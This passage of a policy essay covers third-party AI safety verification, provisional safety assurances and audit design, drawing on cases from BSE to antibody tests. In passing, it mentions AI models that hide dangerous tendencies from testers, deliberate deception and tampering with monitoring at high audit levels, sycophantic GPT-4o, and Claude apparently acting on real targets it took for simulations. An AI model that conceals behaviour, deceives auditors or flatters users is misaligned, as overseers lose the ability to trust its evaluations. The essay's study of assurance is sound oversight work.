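Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023 to turn these private arrangements into a regulated market, and the non-profit Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, promotes its own version. The government would set safety outcomes and license private verifiers to check whether developers achieved them. A developer that joined would need a certificate from one of these verifiers and in return would gain partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier whose clients failed to meet the outcomes could lose its licence.

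Supporters argue that this would build expertise that governments lack, because verifiers would compete to develop better tests and steady demand would give them a reason to hire specialists. The UK roadmap partly supports this argument, because it found that the market offered little incentive to invest in new assurance methods. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, thinks independent verifiers could separate the facts about a model from political decisions about how to act on them.

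In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl expects the competition to work the other way and compares the verifiers to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could take their business to a more compliant competitor if they disliked a rating. Agencies gave top ratings to packages that did not deserve them. The government had approved the agencies, but the penalties came years later and never threatened their survival.

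AI verifiers could have weaker incentives to be accurate than the rating agencies had. Investors wanted accurate ratings because they would lose money on bad loans, but a company buying an AI model may prefer a verifier that approves new features quickly. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other than its developer and customers.

The government also has to notice that a verifier is bad before it can take away the verifier's licence. Suppose a strict verifier's clients cause a catastrophe on average once in 1,000 years and a lenient verifier's clients once in 100. After a decade, there is about a 90% chance that neither group has caused one, in which case the two records would look identical. For common harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, the records would differ much sooner, and Fathom's scheme could work quite well.

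SB 813 as enacted avoids some of Scholl's objections. It gives no protection from lawsuits in exchange for a certificate, and it bars fees that depend on an assessor's findings. But a company that dislikes a finding can still hire a different assessor the next year. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would go further than California by requiring large developers to hire federally licensed verifiers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. If developers have to buy a certificate and can choose who sells it, the comparison with rating agencies becomes much stronger.

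Critics of the payment system have suggested assigning verifiers at random, so that no company could choose a lenient one. Scholl says this would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. Another proposal is for companies and governments to pay into a common fund. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed this idea, and that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to use several evaluators, who would keep full editorial control and get the same access as safety staff. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology sees a drawback in compulsory audits, warning that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement.

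The two sides might agree more easily if someone measured how well the verifiers detect hazards. A licensing agency could check applicants much as government laboratories checked antibody tests in 2020. It would give each applicant a set of models, some deliberately trained to have a dangerous tendency, without saying which. Verifiers could then compete on their detection rates, and the agency could find the lenient ones without waiting for a disaster.

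Such a trial would need many models to give a precise result. A verifier that caught 18 out of 20 hazardous models would have a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 99%. Lending out models that could help with a biological weapon would be dangerous, so the agency would have to use safer substitutes. Models trained to misbehave may also be easier to catch than one that learned to hide its behaviour. SB 813 doesn't require this kind of trial, but California's agency has until January 2028 to decide what an assessor must demonstrate.

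## When provisional reassurance is defensible and when it misleads

California's agency has until January 2028 to decide what an AI assessor must demonstrate, and developers will release many models before then. Regulators and companies often have to say something about safety while the evidence is incomplete. Such a statement can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong, depending on how much people could lose by relying on it and how soon someone would discover the mistake.

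### Nine assurances compared

The last column of the table gives the time from each claim to its correction, withdrawal or replacement.

| Case | Claim | Test behind it | What nobody had validated | Who gained | Trigger for revision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British beef | Everyone can eat it safely | No human cases, and a comparison with scrapie | That BSE crosses between species no more easily than scrapie | Farmers, and the ministry that promoted their interests | Ten cases of a new form of CJD | Almost 6 years |
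| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots will quickly correct an unwanted MCAS activation | Simulator sessions without the faulty sensor's alarms | How pilots respond to all the alarms at once | Boeing | Two crashes | 2 years |
| COVID-19 antibody tests | Accurate enough to sell | Manufacturers' own checks | Sensitivity and specificity | Manufacturers | Poor results in an independent government evaluation | 7 weeks |
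| Makena | Reasonably likely to help babies | A trial with 463 participants | That fewer early births mean healthier babies | The manufacturer | A failed confirmatory trial | About 12 years |
| Tesla Autosteer | Crash rate fell by almost 40% | A before-and-after comparison | Mileage before installation | Tesla | Tesla's use of the figure after a fatal crash | 15 months |
| Epic's sepsis model | It predicts sepsis | Epic's study at three health systems | Accuracy at other hospitals | Epic | Probably outside studies | About 4 years |
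| Anthropic's rating for known chemical and biological weapons | Risk is very low but not negligible | Attacks on the filters | That the filters were running everywhere | Anthropic | Anthropic's discovery of platforms without filters | 6 months |
| Anthropic's account of its cyber incidents | Claude thought real targets were simulated | The models' written reasoning | That this reasoning explained their actions | Anthropic | Anthropic's further experiments | 6 weeks |
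| White House accord | AI "will work as intended" | None yet | The companies' controls | The six companies | None yet | Not revised |

In five of the nine cases, the companies that gained from the claim had also run the test. This gives a company less reason to look for what the test leaves out, though it does not make the claim false.

Corrections came within weeks when someone could quickly collect new evidence. Government laboratories could check antibody tests against stored blood, and Anthropic could restart its models from many points in a transcript, but British officials had to wait for people to fall ill. Makena's confirmatory trial had failed by 2019, but the drug stayed on sale for more than three years afterward.

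People investigate assurances that fail more often than ones that hold, so these cases can't show how often provisional assurances go wrong.

### What an early release is worth

Suppose a developer can release an AI system now or wait a year for better tests. Early access is worth 1 unit a month for 12 months if the system is safe. The system has a 10% chance of containing a hazard, which would cause 20 units of harm a month until someone stopped it. The expected gain is 90% of 12 units, or 10.8.

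The expected loss from releasing the system depends on how quickly monitoring finds the hazard. If it takes two months, the expected loss is 10% of 40 units, or 4, and release is better than waiting by 6.8 units. If it takes twelve months, the expected loss is 24, and release is worse than waiting by 13.2 units. The two options are equal at 5.4 months.

The 10% is a guess, and a poor one if the test hasn't been validated. The table shows the net gain from releasing a system after a clean result, using the earlier example of a strong and a weak test, where 20% of systems have a hazard.

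| Share of hazardous systems the test detects | Chance of a hazard after a clean result | Net gain if monitoring takes 2 months | Net gain if it takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | +10.7 | +5.9 |
| 10% | 18.4% | +2.4 | −34.3 |

A developer that has not validated its test does not know which row applies. Release is worthwhile in either row if monitoring is fast, but if monitoring is slow, the right decision depends entirely on how good the test is.

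Monitoring can also fail. In the original example, suppose monitoring has an even chance of finding the hazard in two months and otherwise takes twelve. The expected loss is then 14 units, which is more than the gain. Release would be worthwhile only if monitoring found the hazard early at least about two times in three.

The calculation also combines everyone's gains and losses, although these may fall on different people. A developer that keeps most of the benefit while the public bears most of the harm would release too early even if it calculated its own gains and losses correctly.

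### Harm that cannot be undone

The calculation assumes that the harm stops when someone finds the hazard. This was roughly true of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI began to withdraw within days. It is not true of a prion infection, which stays in the body after the infected beef has left the shops, or of a dangerous model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

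Suppose the hazard could instead cause a single disaster with a loss of 1,000 units, and the chance of this is 10% in each month of use. Over two months, a hazardous system would have a 19% chance of causing the disaster. Since there is a 10% chance that the system is hazardous, the expected loss is 19 units, so release is now a bad decision even with two-month monitoring. Monitoring may also detect nothing wrong before the disaster happens.

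Expected values are most useful to someone who makes many similar decisions and can recover from the bad ones. The profits from a hundred harmless releases could not undo a pandemic. The estimates are also too uncertain to support a precise answer. Anthropic's figures for novel biological weapons gave a 400-fold range for the chance of a catastrophe, which could easily include both values that favour release and values that favour waiting.

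A developer that waits six months loses at most 6 units in this example and can still decide whether to release the system, but nobody can reverse a release that has caused a disaster.

Early release can be defensible even when the possible harm is irreversible. A death from a drug's side effects is irreversible, but a regulator can stop sales after the first few deaths, so the death toll depends on how quickly monitoring detects the problem. This argument doesn't apply when the first event alone could cause unacceptable harm.

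### Six conditions

When harm stops once it is discovered, the expected harm is the chance of a hazard multiplied by the harm it does each month and by the number of months until someone stops it. The conditions for a defensible provisional assurance follow from these three factors. If the claim covers only what people have tested and states its uncertainty, others can judge the chance of a hazard. Limiting exposure reduces the monthly harm, and keeping exposure reversible lets people stop the harm. A confirmatory study helps people find the hazard sooner, and someone with independent power to withdraw the approval can then act. If nobody does, an expiry date on the approval limits how long the harm continues.

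| Condition | Example that met it | Example that did not |
|---|---|---|
| The claim covers only what people have tested | Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6's alignment because it could not learn enough | Tesla credited all of Autopilot with a fall in crashes that NHTSA had linked to Autosteer |
| The verdict states its uncertainty | Southwood called the risk from BSE remote but warned of the consequences if this was wrong | NHTSA did not mention the missing mileage |
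| Exposure is limited and reversible | Accelerated approval covers only serious diseases, and the FDA can withdraw it | The FDA did not recall antibody tests that clinics had already bought |
| A confirmatory study is under way | Some cancer drugs had a confirmatory trial running when they gained accelerated approval | Many AI medical devices went on sale with no reported clinical study, and their makers did not have to start one |
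| The approval has a validity period | Emergency authorisations for antibody tests were temporary | More than 100 organisations still used Epic's first sepsis model seven years after its release |
| Someone independent can withdraw the approval | The FDA revoked its authorisation of two antibody tests | METR could criticise Anthropic's rating for automated research but could not withdraw it |

Accelerated approval comes closest to meeting all six, but it has no automatic expiry, and its claims can go beyond the evidence. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* counts about 194 uses of surrogate endpoints between 1992 and 2019. In about a third of them, the FDA was using the surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer, often with little or no evidence that it predicted survival.

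Stating the uncertainty was not always enough to keep a provisional reassurance from misleading people. Southwood stated it in 1989, but within two months a minister repeated his conclusion without it. A caveat is harder to drop when it is in the same sentence as the conclusion.

Limits on exposure failed when nobody checked them. Slaughterhouses left spinal cord on carcasses despite the offal ban, and Anthropic's filters did not run on its contractors' platforms. Reassurance can also weaken such limits. Mckernon and Shovelain argue in *Improving the safety of AI evals* that people might take fewer precautions when deploying a certified AI system than an uncertified one, so certification could reduce overall safety. They offer no measurements, but the Phillips Inquiry found something similar in the enforcement of the BSE rules.

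Makena did not come off the market quickly after its confirmatory trial failed. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash, but it did so only after the second, even though it had estimated that there would be further crashes.

In the last two cases, a regulator had to act before anything would change. It may help to have approvals expire unless someone renews them instead, as Lee and colleagues proposed for AI medical devices.

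### How people understand approval and labels

An assurance that meets the first two conditions can still mislead if people think it claims more than it does. In an online trial with 2,944 adults, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin studied how Americans understand drug approval. A quarter of participants believed that the FDA approves only drugs without serious side effects (Medical Xpress, *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits*, 2011), and 39% thought it approves only "extremely effective" ones (Henry, *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*, 2011).

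The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive no explanation, a brief explanation of the uncertainty, or the explanation plus advice on which drug to ask for. Among participants given an explanation, 71% chose a cholesterol drug shown to reduce heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of the control group. Between two heartburn drugs, 53% chose the one with the longer safety record, compared with 34% of the control group. The added advice made no difference to these choices.

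All the choices were hypothetical. Participants also had to imagine their doctor recommending the cholesterol drug that had weaker evidence. Of those who had received only the explanation, 58% said they would ask for the other drug, compared with 49% of the control group.

A fuller summary might help more. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes a one-page table of a drug's benefits and side effects. The table for Abilify, an add-on treatment for depression, shows that patients who took it improved by 3 points more on a 60-point scale than those on placebo. The drug's official label gave no figures for its benefit. In a separate trial with 231 people, 68% of those who saw advertisements with such tables chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw ordinary advertisements. Schwartz and Woloshin developed the table and disclosed that they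 owned shares in a company, Informulary.

Patients may not hear about the uncertainty. Fewer than half of the doctors surveyed for *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* said they told patients when a drug's approval rested on a surrogate endpoint. Few of the American patients interviewed for *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* knew that the FDA had different approval routes, and some thought approval meant that a drug "helps most people".

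Studies of AI labels have reached different results on whether people respond to them. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), which combined 12 interviews with a representative survey of 302 people, reported that a label made people more willing to trust and use AI. But *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found almost no effect. In that study, 520 people each imagined investing an inheritance through one of four advisors: a robo-advisor (automated investment software) with no quality label, one certified by a reliable agency, one with a mathematical proof that it would respect their preferences, or a certified human advisor.

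Neither the certificate nor the proof affected participants' trust much, but their trust changed substantially when the researchers told them whether the investment had succeeded or failed. Judging an advisor by the result is unreliable, since luck also affects returns. It would be even less reliable for judging protection against rare disasters, because a dangerous system may perform well for years.

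### Warnings that change opinions but not decisions

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings, which might seem easier to use than certificates, on 2,610 people. Each participant told a version of GPT-4o about a real personal conflict, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label, a second saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, and a third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth group saw the same warning and also read that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

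Ibrahim and colleagues found that the basic AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reliably make people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. The researchers warn that such labels may give "a false sense of protection".

The study does not rule out a small benefit. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. The strongest warning lowered people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.09, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02. The result does show that a change in what people say about a system is weak evidence that a warning protects them from it.

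### What happens when officials admit uncertainty

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues tested this in November 2020 with 328 British adults, in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022). Half read a hypothetical government announcement that a COVID-19 vaccine was 60% effective. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Everyone was then told that, according to the best research, the vaccine's effectiveness was closer to 40%.

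Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the speaker equally and were equally willing to take the vaccine. Afterwards, both measures fell further in the group that had heard the confident announcement, by 0.34 standard deviations. The confident version also promised that restrictions would end, while the other only said they might, so the difference was not due to the range alone. Participants already had fairly low trust in the government's handling of the pandemic.

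However, readers may not take much notice of stated uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) randomly gave 1,727 Germans one of eight descriptions of a fictitious tinnitus drug. Readers judged its effectiveness about the same whether the text said studies "show" or "indicate" that it works. When the text gave two reasons for doubt, 56% thought the drug might help, compared with 47% when it gave three. But readers who saw all three reasons did not differ significantly from those who saw only one.

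Together, these two experiments suggest that stating uncertainty protects the speaker's credibility better than it protects the listener. Stating it is still worthwhile, but most of the listener's protection has to come from limits on exposure, further studies and the power to withdraw an approval.

### Assurance levels for frontier AI audits

An audit could help readers by stating how thoroughly the auditors checked the company's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from one where auditors mostly accept what the company tells them to one where they assume it may be trying to deceive them.

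| Level | Length | Cost | What auditors can detect | What they may miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Careless practice and selective reporting of tests | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
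| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

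Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, less time than an AAL-1 audit usually takes. An AAL-2 audit compares a company's policies with its practice, so it might have found that Anthropic's filters were off on the contractor platforms, but only if the auditors had chosen to examine those platforms.

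If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. At AAL-3 and above, where the company could lose most from an unfavourable finding, they also want someone other than the company to pay for the audit.

The levels mostly describe how much auditors can see and how little they have to take on trust. They do not directly measure how often the auditors' tests detect a hazard. Brundage and colleagues accept that even an AAL-3 audit could miss weaknesses shared across the industry, such as unknown flaws in the best alignment techniques. Readers would therefore need to know the tests' detection rates as well as the level.

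### How long a finding should last

Brundage and colleagues also propose that each certificate list the model version, safety settings and means of access it covers. If any of these changed significantly, the certificate would automatically be suspended until auditors had reviewed the change. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would prompt extra reviews, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour.

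Suppose a developer updates a model monthly, and each update has a 3% chance of making a safety finding false. The chance that the finding no longer holds is about 9% after three months and about 31% after a year. An annual audit would be too infrequent for that model, though it might be frequent enough for the company's rules on staff access.

There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review. If every small update triggers one, auditors will spend their time on trivial changes. If only major releases do, many small updates could add up to a large change that nobody has examined.

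More detailed certificates may also have to expire sooner, according to *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a blog post from RTAU, a British government unit. A certificate for one version of a model with fixed settings may be out of date within weeks. One certifying only that a company manages risk well could last for years, but customers would learn much less about the model from it.

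### Safety cases

A safety case argues that a system is safe in a stated use, and puts the scope of that claim and the evidence for it into one document. The author starts with an overall claim and divides it into smaller ones, each with evidence that a reviewer can check. Suppose a developer claims that a model on its own website, with filters running, will not help a novice make a biological weapon. The case might depend on four smaller claims:

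- The filters block dangerous requests, because skilled attackers with a month to try could not get past them.
- The filters run everywhere that people can use the model, because staff have listed every point of access and sent a test request through each.
- Monitoring finds a breach within a day, because it found most of the breaches that testers staged.
- The company can close access within an hour, because staff have practised doing so.

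In February 2026 Anthropic had evidence for the first claim but not the second. Writing down the second claim might have exposed the missing evidence, but Anthropic did not consider the contractor platforms a risk and could have left them off the list.

If each of the four claims has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is only 81%. A reviewer who finds each claim convincing could therefore be too confident in a conclusion that depends on all of them. But the system may still be safe if one claim is false, for example because nobody tries to misuse it.

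A safety case can't make an unvalidated test reliable. DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme relied on 11 tests of situational awareness, nine of which examined the same thing. The developer usually writes the case and wants to release the model, so a reviewer should look for missing claims as well as weak evidence. At AAL-2, auditors would verify most or all aspects of a company's safety cases. Brundage and colleagues also want research on similar arguments that cover a whole company.

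### Objections to stricter conditions

Perfect validation will never come, as some developers may object, and the OECD accepts that some tests will have to be used without it. The conditions therefore let a developer release a system on weak evidence if any harm would be limited and quickly detected. Even a rough check can be very useful. The government's panel of blood samples for antibody tests was small, but a test as poor as the one reportedly sold to Laredo would almost certainly have failed it.

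A more serious objection is that delay also leads to deaths, which is the main argument for accelerated approval. Some people with advanced cancer choose to accept the uncertainty. But *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* notes that many patients want to be confident that a drug will extend their lives, and some would wait longer for that evidence. Cancer patients can at least make this choice themselves, whereas people harmed by an attacker using an AI model never agreed to the risk.

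A gradual release can keep much of the benefit that a delay would lose. In the original example, suppose the developer gives the system to 10% of users for two months and to everyone else for the remaining ten. The expected gain falls from 10.8 to 9.2 units. If the first group's use reveals any hazard within those two months, the expected loss falls from 4 to 0.4, so the net gain is 8.8 units instead of 6.8. But if the hazard appears only two months after everyone has access, the net gain falls to 4.8. The first group therefore has to be large enough, and similar enough to later users, to reveal the problem.

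Officials may also fear that saying nothing will alarm people or leave them to believe rumours. Silence can mislead, as when the FAA did not publish its estimate of further 737 MAX crashes. But admitting uncertainty carelessly can also do harm. Batteux and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which very vague statements about a new vaccine reduced trust and willingness to take it, and suggest that more precise information might avoid this.

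A developer could report, for example, that three weeks of tests found no sign that its model can break into a hospital's network, and that the same tests detected this ability in 18 of 20 models known to have it. It could add that it has not tested whether the model can attack power stations, that only vetted security firms have access, and that the finding lapses on 1 June or at the next update, whichever comes first. If nobody has measured the detection rate, the developer can say so.
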